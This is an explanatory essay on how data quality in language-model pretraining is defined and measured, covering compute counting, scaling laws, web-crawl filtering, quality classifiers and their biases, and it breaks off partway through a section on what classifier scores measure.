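# Data Quality in AI Training: Why It Has No Agreed Measure and What That Means for Compute-Based Rules

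## Training data, compute and loss

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a piece of writing. Developers usually describe its training with one number each for the size of the model, the amount of text and the amount of computation. Researchers have no agreed unit for the worth of the text, which they call data quality.

Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), is a typical case. The largest model has 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) using 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Its design is nearly the same as that of earlier Llama models, and Meta attributes the performance gains mainly to better and more diverse data and to larger scale. The report gives a figure for the increase in scale, almost fifty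 times the computation used for the largest Llama 2 model, but supports the claim of better data only with a description of the cleaning procedure.

### Tokens, parameters and loss

Before training, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens. A common word is usually one token, while a rare one such as "deduplication" may become three or four. The dataset in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) had 16.2 billion words, which became 22.9 billion tokens, about 1.4 per word. A different tokenizer would have produced a different count from the same text.

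Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. A straight line, y = mx + c, has two of them, and fitting the line to data means finding good values for m and c. A language model has billions, and training shifts them a little at a time.

In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris". The training procedure then changes the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually follows. A pretrained model may continue a question with four more questions, as an exam paper would. Post-training, which comes later and uses example conversations, ratings and tasks, trains it to answer. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents an open model from the Allen Institute for AI in unusual detail. For that model,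 the stages before post-training took over 90 per cent of the compute.

Loss measures how wrong a model's predictions are. For one token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, one quarter gives 1.39, and one in a hundred gives 4.6. A model's loss is the average over many tokens. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 1.39 is a perplexity of 4. This means that, on average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

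A large model can memorise some of its training text, so researchers measure loss on held-out data, which is text they keep out of training. Kaplan and colleagues set aside 660 million of their 22.9 billion tokens for this.

Loss also depends on the test text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) reports the loss of its model, Chinchilla, on many kinds of text. It uses bits per byte, a unit that allows comparison between models with different tokenizers. Chinchilla's loss was 0.337 on computer code from GitHub and 1.026 on chat logs from a forum for users of the Ubuntu operating system. Code is easier to predict because it has fixed syntax and a lot of repetition. A loss figure alone therefore doesn't show whether a low value comes from a good model or an easy text.

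### Counting computation

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Kaplan and colleagues give a shortcut for it:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six comes from counting the operations needed for each token. To process a token, the model multiplies each parameter by some value and adds the result to a running sum, which is two operations per parameter, or 2N in total. A second pass, backwards through the model, works out how to adjust the parameters and uses about twice as many operations, or 4N. Each token therefore takes about 6N operations.

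The shortcut is accurate enough for most purposes, though it omits some smaller items, such as part of the computation that relates each token to earlier ones in the same passage. Hoffmann and colleagues compared it with a detailed count for six models, which was between 1 per cent lower and 10 per cent higher.

For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

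Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one NVIDIA A100, a chip common in AI training at the time, performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at its rated speed. The run above would need about 190,000 chip-weeks at that speed. In practice it would need more, because chips in real training runs operate well below their rated speed. Ettinger and colleagues reached 41 to 43 per cent of the rated speed in theirs.

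For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for any one token, N counts only the parameters in use. Trinity Large, listed in a table of recent models in *UberWeb* (2026), has 400 billion parameters in total but only 13 billion active per token. Training it on 17 trillion tokens comes to 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a twenty-fifth of the compute in the example above for the same total parameter count. In the same table, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens (4.8 × 10²² FLOP) has almost the same training compute as a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 9 trillion (5.4 × 10²² FLOP).

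D counts the training tokens, and no term in the formula depends on which tokens the developer used. A trillion tokens of cookie notices and a trillion tokens of textbooks both enter as 10¹², and training on either takes the same amount of compute.

Runs that use the same compute can still produce different results. *Data, Data Everywhere* (Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2024) reports training one 2-billion-parameter design on 300 billion tokens from each of three versions of the data, which by the formula took 3.6 × 10²¹ FLOP per run. Raw text gave an average accuracy of 57.18 per cent on a set of language tests. Removing duplicates raised it to 58.93, and filtering out low-quality documents as well raised it to 59.50. These gains are modest. The choice of which near-duplicates to keep mattered almost as much as removing duplicates, since giving priority to older copies over newer ones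 raised the average from 58.93 to 60.47.

Some laws apply only to models above a fixed amount of training compute.

### The basic scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss, usually from N and D. Hoffmann and colleagues proposed the version that Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, still rate as arguably the most popular:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and endless training text. It is above zero because language is never fully predictable. Many words could follow "She ordered a", so even a perfect predictor can't be certain of the next one. A/Nᵃ is the loss added by the model's finite size, and B/Dᵇ is the loss added by the finite amount of training text. Both shrink as N and D grow, but more and more slowly. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the five constants E, A, B, a and b by training over 400 models,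 from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and finding the values that best matched the models' losses.

A developer can combine the law with C ≈ 6ND to find the N and D that give the lowest L for the available C. Earlier work by Kaplan and colleagues implied that a developer with ten times the compute should train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and token count should grow at about the same rate, so each would increase by a factor of roughly 3.2.

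"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" tested its scaling law by training Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used the same amount of compute as the older Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens of nearly the same mixture of text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a large range of tests. Models trained with equal compute can thus perform differently even when the mixture of text is nearly the same, but the scaling law can predict this difference because it includes both the number of parameters (N) and the number of training tokens (D).

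The constants are less certain than their decimal places suggest. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from a published graph and refitted the formula. Their values differ because the 2022 paper rounded its constants too coarsely and its fitting software stopped before reaching the best fit. The table below uses the unrounded 2022 constants and gives the loss each fit predicts for the example of 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens.

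| Fit | E | A | a | B | b | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (2022) | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 | 1.81 |
| Refit (2024) | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 | 1.89 |

In the refit, the predicted loss is the sum of 1.817 for E (the lowest possible loss), 0.044 for finite model size and 0.032 for finite training text. Doubling the text to 30 trillion tokens would lower the loss by only 0.007. The original constants predict a total loss of 1.813, which is below the refit's value for E, so under the refit no model of any size could reach it.

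Both predictions extrapolate far beyond the models used for the fit, which Mlodozeniec and Frei show is risky. For four published sets of training runs, they searched for alternative constants that fit the data at least as well as those from the standard procedure. They then extended the curves to 300 times the largest compute in each set. The curves' estimates of the compute needed for a given loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146, depending on the set.

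The constants also depend on the training text. All the runs behind the 2022 fit used one dataset, MassiveText, which was 45 per cent pages from a web collection called MassiveWeb, 30 per cent books, 10 per cent news, 10 per cent from a public web dataset called C4, 4 per cent code and 1 per cent Wikipedia. E is the unpredictability of that mixture, so a different mixture would have a different E. Kaplan and colleagues likewise present their numbers as specific to their own training set and tokenizer.

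Some findings hold across datasets. When Hoffmann and colleagues repeated one of their experiments on C4 alone and on GitHub code alone, the best policy in both cases was still to grow N and D at nearly the same rate. However, Besiroglu and colleagues cite 2024 work by Bi and colleagues, which found that better data favours fewer tokens per parameter. The basic law does not capture this effect because D only counts tokens, though later researchers have added a term for quality.

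### From web crawl to training set

Most of the tokens come from the web, chiefly through Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that copies pages more or less indiscriminately. Held, in *Data, Data, and Data*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, puts its size at about 10¹⁴ tokens and describes most of it as "garbage (or worse)". Developers turn it into training text by extracting the text, selecting languages, removing duplicates, filtering, and mixing the result with other sources. The order varies. Ettinger and colleagues report how many documents survived at each point for Olmo 3:

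| Point in the process | Web documents remaining |
|---|---|
| Raw crawl | 252.6 billion |
| After rule-based filters and selection of English | 38.8 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| In the final mix | 3.15 billion |

About one document in eighty made it.

Text extraction separates the main text of a web page from the surrounding HTML code, menus, adverts and cookie notices. Developers have to decide what to keep. For Llama 3, Meta built its own extractor to preserve mathematics and code, then removed Markdown formatting marks because it found in tests that they harmed the model.

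**Language selection.** A small classifier predicts the language of each page. The Olmo 3 team kept only English, and *CuraWeb* (2026) describes a dataset of pages classified as English with confidence above 0.5. Meta sorted documents into 176 languages and made multilingual text 8 per cent of the final mix. The right choice of languages depends on who will use the model, so measuring the text cannot determine it.

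**Removal of duplicates.** Much of the text on the web is duplicated. In the CuraWeb pipeline, removing exact copies alone cut 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. All five web-text pipelines compared in *CORTEX* (2026) remove duplicates, but developers disagree about how far to go. The Laguna team, in *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), removes near-copies only within each snapshot of the web, because pages that recur across snapshots are more likely to contain relevant facts, and models trained this way did better on tests of knowledge. Ettinger and colleagues, who developed Olmo 3, also regard frequent copying as a weak sign of quality. But they removed copies across the entire crawl so that they could later repeat the documents they rated highest, up to seven times each.

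Meta deleted any line from its training data that appeared more than six times in a batch of 30 million documents. Staff who checked the deleted lines found leftover menus and cookie warnings, but also a good deal of high-quality text. Meta kept the rule because test scores improved.

**Filtering.** Simple rules remove pages from blocked sites, pages that are too short or too long, and pages full of symbols or spam phrases. People write the blocklist and set the limits. Many developers then score the remaining documents with a classifier trained on examples of good and bad text that people have picked. For Olmo 3, the good examples included chatbot conversations and answers from a Reddit forum that explains things in simple terms, and the bad ones were a sample of ordinary web text. Kaplan and colleagues had used a cruder test of human approval, taking web pages only if a Reddit post linking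 to them had earned at least three "karma", the site's points for upvotes. The Laguna team deliberately keeps some middling and lower-quality text for variety.

**Mixing.** Finally, the developer decides how much of each source to use. The Olmo 3 mix of 5.93 trillion tokens is 76 per cent web pages, 14 per cent academic PDFs and 7 per cent code, with small amounts of mathematics, scientific papers and encyclopedia text. The code appears about three times and the mathematical web pages more than four times, so the shares do not reflect how much of each source was available. Ettinger and colleagues chose the proportions by training many tiny models on different mixes and predicting which mix would do best on a set of tests. The winning mix changed when they changed the tests to favour question answering, mathematics or code, so the choice of data depended largely on the choice of tests.

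According to Parmar and colleagues, the most common way to weight English sources used to be by hand, following "intuitive perceptions of quality". They add that most leading developers do not disclose how they turn raw sources into a finished training set, so outsiders cannot tell which of these choices those developers made.

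## What people mean by data quality

Developers seldom explain what those perceptions consist of. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) point out that the paper on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cites Wikipedia as a high-quality source without saying what makes it one. In *Data, Data, Data*, a Stanford lecture, Rose Wang defines high-quality data first as "Wikipedia-like", then by rules of thumb, and then as "textbook-like", interrupting herself before each change.

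Data quality usually means one of four things: freedom from error, fitness for use, resemblance to trusted text, or contribution to a trained model's performance.

### Four definitions

On the simplest view, good data has no mistakes. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) models each recorded item as x + ε, where x is the true value and ε is noise, and quality is highest when ε is zero for every item. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey, lists factual inaccuracies, grammatical errors and inconsistent formatting as mistakes in text. The formula suits thermometer readings better than text, since a poem or an opinion has no true value to compare it with.

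Fitness for use comes from research on product quality. Wang and Strong (1996), in *Beyond accuracy*, applied it to business databases, defining quality data as data that suits the people who use it, and then asked those people what they needed. They collected 179 possible attributes from 137 people with experience of using data at work. Another 355, all business-school alumni, rated the importance of 118 attributes, and a statistical analysis of the ratings grouped them into 20 dimensions. After a sorting exercise with 30 more volunteers, Wang and Strong kept fifteen dimensions in four categories:

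| Category | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Intrinsic | Accuracy, objectivity, believability, reputation |
| Contextual | Added value, relevance, timeliness, completeness, appropriate amount |
| Representational | Interpretability, ease of understanding, consistent format, concise format |
| Accessibility | Ease of access, security of access |

The alumni rated accuracy as the most important attribute, but it is only one of the fifteen dimensions. The scheme also assumes a human reader. When the data is used to train a model, security of access does not affect what the model learns, and a training run cannot be surveyed about how much the other dimensions matter.

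Quality can also mean resemblance to trusted text. A developer chooses examples of good text, and a filtering classifier rates other text by its similarity to them. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) lists the examples used for several early models. OpenAI used Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit for GPT-3. Google used Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites for PaLM, and Meta used pages that Wikipedia cites for the first LLaMA.

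The definition by contribution ignores the look of the text and considers only the model that comes out. Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry (2024), in *DsDm*, state it as an optimisation problem. Given a pool of documents, the best training set of size k is:

S* = the set S of k documents that minimises Loss(A(S), T)

Here A is the training procedure, A(S) is the model it produces from S, and T is a set of target tasks. The formula doesn't include grammar, truth or style. *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning* (2026) uses a practical version, in which a measure tracks quality if training on the text it scores highly produces lower perplexity and better answers under a fixed training budget. One could call this fitness for use, with training as the use, except that fitness is determined by a measured result instead of someone's judgement.

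### Where the definitions disagree

Accurate data can still be unfit for use. Wang and Strong describe an investment firm whose managers believed their data was perfect because it was accurate. The staff who worked with it found that some figures arrived too late for their tasks. Others had no stated currency or unit, so a reader could not always tell dollars from yen or thousands from millions.

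Text can also resemble trusted writing without being true. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the GPT-3 filter from its published description and used it to score 9,900 articles from factually reliable news outlets and 7,700 from unreliable ones. The scores did not differ significantly between the two groups. The filter measured only words and phrases, and a false story written like a newspaper article contains much the same ones as a true story. Changing a document's style can also change whether a filter accepts it. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, reformatted web documents to look like Wikipedia articles. For about 7 per cent of the documents, this turned a rejection into an acceptance by the filter behind FineWeb-Edu, a dataset of educational web pages.

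Text with few errors can contribute less to a model's training than messier text, as Engstrom and colleagues found in an experiment. They estimated how much each piece of a web dataset would help a small model with a given task, then trained on the pieces with the highest estimates. One task was SQuAD, a set of reading questions about Wikipedia passages. The selected text included a garbled advertisement for leather sofas in Toronto and a corrupted dictionary page with lines like "There can be adventurer soils". Another method, which selected text by its similarity to SQuAD, chose clean prose about the Greek Bible and the Soviet wartime government, but it produced a worse model. These examples are a few samples from millions, so they can't show that the sofa advertisement itself helped, but a proofreader would have made a different selection.

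In the same experiment, selecting text by similarity to SQuAD did not reliably beat selecting it at random. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, also found that text more similar to a trusted set is not always more useful for training. They filtered web text by its similarity to various trusted sets, keeping ever smaller top-scoring fractions. Stricter filtering generally made models better at school science questions. For most of the trusted sets, however, it eventually made them worse at predicting the trusted text, and for two sets they ended up worse than a model trained on unfiltered web text. Nait Saada and colleagues explain that a page's classifier score rises with its distance from ordinary web text as well as its closeness to the trusted set, so much of the benefit comes from removing bad pages.

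The remaining two disagreements come from Longpre and colleagues, who in 2023 trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on versions of two public datasets, changing the age of the text, the filter or the mix of sources. When they scored the text with the classifier used for PaLM, biomedical papers, academic writing and code all scored low. Yet biomedical papers are fit for use in a medical model, and removing them lowered performance on biomedical questions by 5.8 per cent. Removing the academic papers raised performance on academic questions by 2.2 per cent, although by the same reasoning it should have lowered it. Removing the pages from Common Crawl lowered performance on academic questions by 5.9 per cent. Common Crawl supplied about twice as much of the text as the academic papers did, which may explain part of the gap, and each figure comes from a single model.

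### Properties that people confuse with quality

Wang and Strong count relevance, timeliness and amount as dimensions of data quality. Researchers who train language models usually treat the three separately, because improving one can make another worse.

Longpre and colleagues compared two filters that each removed 27 per cent of C4, which separates the effect of quality from that of quantity. Removing the lowest-scoring text raised average performance on question answering by 1.2 per cent, while removing the highest-scoring text lowered it by 3.1 per cent. Quantity still mattered, since the best result came from the mildest filter they tested, which kept 91 per cent of the text.

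Diversity in this sense is a property of a collection, not of a single document. *CuraWeb* optimises quality, redundancy and diversity as three separate quantities. Relevance depends on what the model is for, so good training text for a legal model differs from good training text for a model that writes code.

Newer training text is better only for questions about recent matters. Longpre and colleagues trained models on versions of C4 that ended in 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. Each year between the training text and the test lowered scores by about 0.4 points on average, even after further training on examples from the test's period. Scores fell whether the training text was older or newer than the test, so the 2022 model did worse than older models on tests from the Obama years.

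Text that scores high on quality is not always harmless. In the study by Longpre and colleagues, books had some of the highest quality scores but were also the most toxic source, because well-edited novels contain swearing and sex. The scoring instructions for CuraWeb list safety as a separate dimension, alongside four for expression, such as grammar and coherence, and four for value, such as knowledge and reasoning.

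Developers disagree about what else counts as quality. The 11-part scheme in *Learning from the Best, Differently* (2025) includes difficulty as one aspect of a document's quality and usefulness. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) describes a small model whose developers graded quality, difficulty and knowledge density separately and declined to merge them into one score. A merged score can hide flaws. *propella-1* (2026) reports an audit of Nemotron-CC, a web dataset sorted into five quality tiers by classifiers. Higher tiers were better on average, but the "high" tier still contained marketing copy, thin articles and incomplete pages.

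### Documents, datasets and processes

Scoring documents one at a time has a problem that grading more properties doesn't fix. In *What is data quality?*, a note published at Stanford, Xie asks the reader to imagine that the web contains a million copies of its best document. Any score that depends only on the document gives every copy the same top mark. A developer who needs a million documents and takes the highest scorers ends up with one document repeated a million times. This dataset has the highest possible average score but is nearly worthless, because the model learns little after the first few copies.

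Removing duplicates solves this case, but a million different articles explaining the same theorem would raise the same difficulty. A document's value depends on what else is in the set, and a score computed from the document alone cannot reflect that. The method of Engstrom and colleagues has this limitation even though it is designed to measure contribution directly. It estimates a fixed effect for each document and adds up the effects, regardless of which other documents are in the set.

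The argument also applies to collections without any repetition. *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (2026) describes models trained on two kinds of text about fictional people: plain statements of who is related to whom, and worked examples that follow a chain of relationships to a final person. On questions that needed a relationship missing from the worked examples, mixtures beat either kind alone. Chains of four steps needed a larger share of plain statements than chains of two or three. If a scoring rule ranked all the plain statements above all the worked examples, or the other way round, taking the top scorers from a large enough supply would give a set of only one kind, which is worse than a mixture. A developer could avoid this problem by recalculating the scores after each addition to the set, but each score would then apply to a document only as part of a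 particular set.

The alternative is to score the whole dataset by training a model on it and testing the model. Xie accepts that this is well defined, though expensive, and raises two objections. First, two random samples from the same source will give somewhat different results, and scoring them separately would attribute that chance difference to the data. Second, scaling laws predict how performance changes as a developer draws more text from one source, but a score for a fixed set of documents leaves out the source, so it doesn't connect the results from a small sample to those from a large one.

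Xie would therefore treat quality as a property of the process that generates the data, including all its sources, filters and proportions. The quality of a process at a given training budget is the average score of the datasets it would produce at that budget. The process can change with the budget, for example by filtering more strictly when the budget is smaller.

This answers both objections, but estimating an average takes several training runs instead of the one needed for a dataset score. A buyer or outside inspector who receives a finished dataset with no account of how it was made also cannot sample from the process, so the dataset score may be the only one available to them.

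### Informal writing and dialect

In 2022, Gururangan and colleagues tested whose writing the GPT-3 filter would have kept by running their replica of it on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. Larger schools scored higher, as did schools in richer, more urban areas where more adults had degrees. Each effect was small: a one-percentage-point rise in a school's average score was associated with a doubling of local home values, or with a 17-point rise in the share of adults with degrees. Together, the school and neighbourhood factors accounted for 14 per cent of the variation between schools.

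Subject matter had a larger influence. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food, while using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points. For essays from an English-language exam, the filter's scores correlated only weakly with the examiners' marks (0.12) but differed greatly by essay question. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored below fan fiction. These results show that filtering for resemblance to Wikipedia, books and news favors certain subjects and registers, and affects some groups of writers more than others. They don't show that a model would have learned more from the rejected articles, because Gururangan and colleagues trained no language models on them.

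African American Language is a variety of English with consistent grammatical rules of its own. "He be driving" follows those rules but breaks the rules of standard English, so even freedom from error depends on which grammar the judge applies. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 training datasets for African American Language. They identified it in 0.18 per cent of documents in a lightly filtered dataset and 0.0009 per cent in FineWeb-Edu. These counts are rough, because human annotators found recognisable features of the dialect in fewer than half of the flagged texts they checked. Most of the 16 filters tested in the paper were more likely to keep the English associated with white Americans than African American Language.

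Deas and colleagues propose defining quality as how faithfully a text represents the way native speakers use the language. By that standard, some of the dialect text that survives filtering is poor, including imitations posted by companies on social media. The definition is hard to apply consistently. Three native-speaker annotators largely agreed on whether a native speaker had written a text, but they hardly agreed at all on whether it was suitable for a language model to produce.

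### Toxic text

Longpre and colleagues found that removing text flagged by a toxicity classifier, such as insults and slurs, made models less likely to produce toxic language but also worse at recognising it. The strictest filter lowered average question-answering performance by 2.7 per cent, though it also discarded 39 per cent of the text. Removing the least toxic 8 per cent instead raised performance by 1.7 per cent.

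Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) went further in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* and deliberately added toxic text to the training data. They trained models of about one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, which made up as much as a quarter of the mix. They then tried several ways to make each model less toxic. Prompting adds an instruction to be respectful. Steering shifts the model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity while it writes. Preference training (DPO) trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives toxicity on one test, from 0 to 100, and loss on ordinary web text.

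| Treatment | Toxicity, clean data | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean data | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompting | 32.12 | 29.07 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Preference training | 38.86 | 27.45 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

The 4chan text made the model more toxic without treatment but less toxic with it. Strong steering damaged general ability, as the loss of 3.23 shows, but the 4chan model with weak steering was less toxic than the clean model with strong steering, and its general ability suffered much less. Li and colleagues suggest that a model with few toxic examples represents toxicity in a way that overlaps with more common ideas, so suppressing it disturbs those ideas too. More examples make toxicity easier to isolate.

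The result comes from small models and a single toxic source, and the models with 4chan text also trained on more tokens in total. The best share of 4chan text on this test was about 10 per cent for steering and 15 per cent for preference training, so there is no general recommended share. The result is awkward for the definition by contribution, because the same forum posts count as bad data if the developer tests the model straight after pretraining and as good data if the developer tests it after steering.

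### Computer code

Developers include code in the training data of models meant mainly for prose, although code resembles an encyclopedia even less than a forum post does. They do this partly because of evidence that code improves reasoning. *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025) reviews several such findings, including gains in mathematics and in translating sentences into formal commands.

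The size of the benefit is hard to determine. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) distinguishes adding code to a fixed amount of prose from replacing prose with code. Replacement also reduces the amount of prose, so a model could benefit from added code but do worse when code replaces prose. The effects also vary between similar tests. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compares models whose training data contained 25, 35 and 45 per cent code. At one billion parameters, more code was correlated with lower accuracy on two tests of whether one sentence follows from another, and with slightly higher accuracy on a third. Three proportions are few for a correlation, and the paper warns that small-scale results may not hold for larger models.

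*Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports another trade-off in reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success. Practice on code improved coding but harmed mathematics, while practice on logic puzzles did the reverse. Whether code is good data for reasoning therefore depends on which kind of reasoning the developer tests.

### Definitions without a task

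Some researchers have tried to define quality without choosing any tests. Nait Saada and colleagues propose that dataset A is better than dataset B if a model trained on A predicts B more accurately than a model trained on B does. This would be impossible with a perfect training procedure, because training on B would then be the best preparation for predicting B, but it does happen in real training. When they scrambled the word order in varying shares of documents, models trained on less scrambled collections mostly did better even on the more scrambled ones. Web text ranked by a quality classifier showed no such pattern.

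In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) define epiplexity as the amount of learnable structure in a dataset. A file of random passwords is unpredictable but has no such structure. A page that repeats one line has little, and the source code of an algorithm has a lot. A rough estimate of epiplexity is the area between a model's loss curve during training and its final loss. They find that epiplexity correlates with performance on unfamiliar tasks, but caution that it doesn't guarantee a dataset will be useful for any particular task.

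Both proposals measure something that depends on more than the text. The comparison between datasets holds only for a given training procedure and number of examples. Epiplexity depends on the learner's computing power, because a pattern that a model lacks the power to detect looks like noise to it. Xie suggests averaging over the tasks, models and budgets that developers use, which would give a single figure, but someone would have to decide how to weight them. A claim that one dataset is better than another is incomplete unless it specifies the model, the purpose and the budget.

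## Scores for single documents

A developer filtering a web crawl has billions of pages to accept or reject and can't train a model to test each one. Instead, a program gives each page a quality score, which estimates its worth as training text, and the developer discards pages that score below a cut-off. Almost none of these scores depends on the model, the purpose or the budget. Most don't depend on the other pages either, so a million copies of an excellent page would all pass.

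### Hand-written rules

The scores that take the least compute are the simple counts behind hand-written rules. *Meta-rater* (Zhuang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) combines 25 scores. Eleven are of this kind, including the number of words, the mean word length, the share of lines that end in a full stop or similar mark, and the share of words that contain no letters.

These rules measure whether a page has the form of ordinary prose. Menus and spam usually fail, but so does a lot of technical writing. In "x = 3 + 4", for example, four of the five words contain no letters. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model built for coding and reasoning, describes a test of a standard set of rules, at their usual limits, on the mathematical, scientific and programming web pages the company had already chosen for training. The rules would have removed 80 to 88 per cent of the tokens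 in each subject, about 1.8 trillion in all.

The loss in general web text is smaller. In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) found that rules of this kind, together with a perplexity filter, removed 18.1 per cent of the tokens that the FineWeb-Edu classifier rates highly. When they exempted the highly rated pages, a model's score on MMLU, a broad exam of school and professional subjects, rose from 54.1 to 57.5, while its average on nine other tests fell from 60.9 to 60.6.

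Reflection AI now searches for its rules by computer. A language model rates a few thousand pages in each subject from 0 to 4, and the search compares candidate rules by their efficiency:

efficiency = (mean rating of the kept text − mean rating of all the text) / share of tokens removed

A rule that removes 20 per cent of the tokens and raises the mean rating from 2.0 to 2.3 has an efficiency of 1.5. Removing pages at random has an expected efficiency of zero. Staff read samples of what each leading rule would remove before they adopt it. This method leaves less guesswork in setting the limits, but the resulting rules only approximate the language model's ratings, with less compute, and reproduce any errors in them.

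### Perplexity under a reference model

Developers can also train a small reference model on trusted text, such as Wikipedia and books, and measure its perplexity on each web page, which is lower when the page is easier for the model to predict. They keep the pages with low perplexity. Gibberish gets a high perplexity, but so may a good page on a subject the trusted text doesn't cover. A page that repeats one sentence fifty times gets a low perplexity because repetition is easy to predict.

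In the Meta-rater experiments, selecting the text with the lowest perplexity gave worse results than selecting at random. Zhuang and colleagues used many methods to select 30 billion tokens each from the same public dataset, trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on each selection, and tested it on eight tasks. Average accuracy was 43.78 per cent with random selection and 41.53 per cent with lowest-perplexity selection, which scored lower in general knowledge, commonsense reasoning and reading comprehension. Zhuang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which perplexity filtering helped, so the outcome probably depends on the reference model and on which part of the perplexity range the developer keeps.

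### Classifiers: from reference set to cut-off

The filtering classifier in *DataComp-LM* (DCLM, 2024) compares pages by their single words and pairs of adjacent words. Its examples of good text, like some of those for Olmo 3, are chatbot instructions with their answers and popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations.

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *The data-quality illusion*, the October 2025 version of their study at Apple, set out the whole procedure. One of their filters works like this:

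1. The reference set is OpenOrca, a collection of 3 million answers written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The pool to be filtered is RedPajama-V2, a web dataset of 32 trillion tokens.
2. A small model converts each document into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers. Documents with similar content get similar lists.
3. The classifier trains on equal numbers of documents from the two collections. It learns a weight for each of the 384 numbers. For a new page it multiplies the numbers by their weights, adds up the results to get a total z, and converts that into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula s = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).
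4. The developer scores a sample of web pages to see how the scores are spread, chooses a fraction to keep, and sets the cut-off at the score that this fraction exceeds.

A page's score alone doesn't determine whether the page is good enough to keep. Suppose a page has a total of 1.1, which gives a score of 0.75. If 10 per cent of the sampled pages score above 0.70 and 5 per cent score above 0.80, the page passes a filter that keeps the top 10 per cent but fails one that keeps the top 5 per cent.

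There is also no standard cutoff score for keeping a document. Reflection AI sorted its English web text into twenty tiers by score and found that the smallest models did best when trained on the top three tiers and the largest when trained on the top six. Nait Saada and colleagues looked for a similar trend across model sizes and training budgets but found none that stood out clearly from the noise.

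The reference set also affects which pages survive, sometimes for reasons unrelated to their content. OpenOrca's answers are shorter than most web pages, and the classifier trained on them gave short pages higher scores. Changing the lengths of the OpenOrca examples didn't remove this bias. It disappeared only when Nait Saada and colleagues also matched the lengths of the ordinary web pages used for comparison. A classifier trained on KnowledgePile, a set of scientific blogs and papers, had no such bias. A long essay could therefore pass with KnowledgePile as the reference set and fail with OpenOrca.

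Models also differ depending on which documents a filter keeps. Zhuang and colleagues tested a score based on word frequencies, using first books and then Wikipedia as the reference set. Compared with random selection, choosing text that resembled books raised commonsense reasoning scores by 2.99 points and slightly lowered general knowledge scores. Choosing text that resembled Wikipedia raised general knowledge scores by 2.15 points and lowered commonsense reasoning scores by 2.07.

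### What the classifier's score measures

The usual argument for classifiers is that trusted text would be ideal for training but there isn't enough of it, so a classifier is used to find more text like it. If so, stricter filtering should produce models that predict the trusted text better. The Apple study tested this by training 350-million-parameter models on about 8 billion tokens each. The filters used five reference sets: OpenOrca, KnowledgePile, a collection of mathematical web pages, the DCLM combination, and ARC-Easy, a set of 2,250 school science questions. Each filtered set was large enough that no model had to repeat text.

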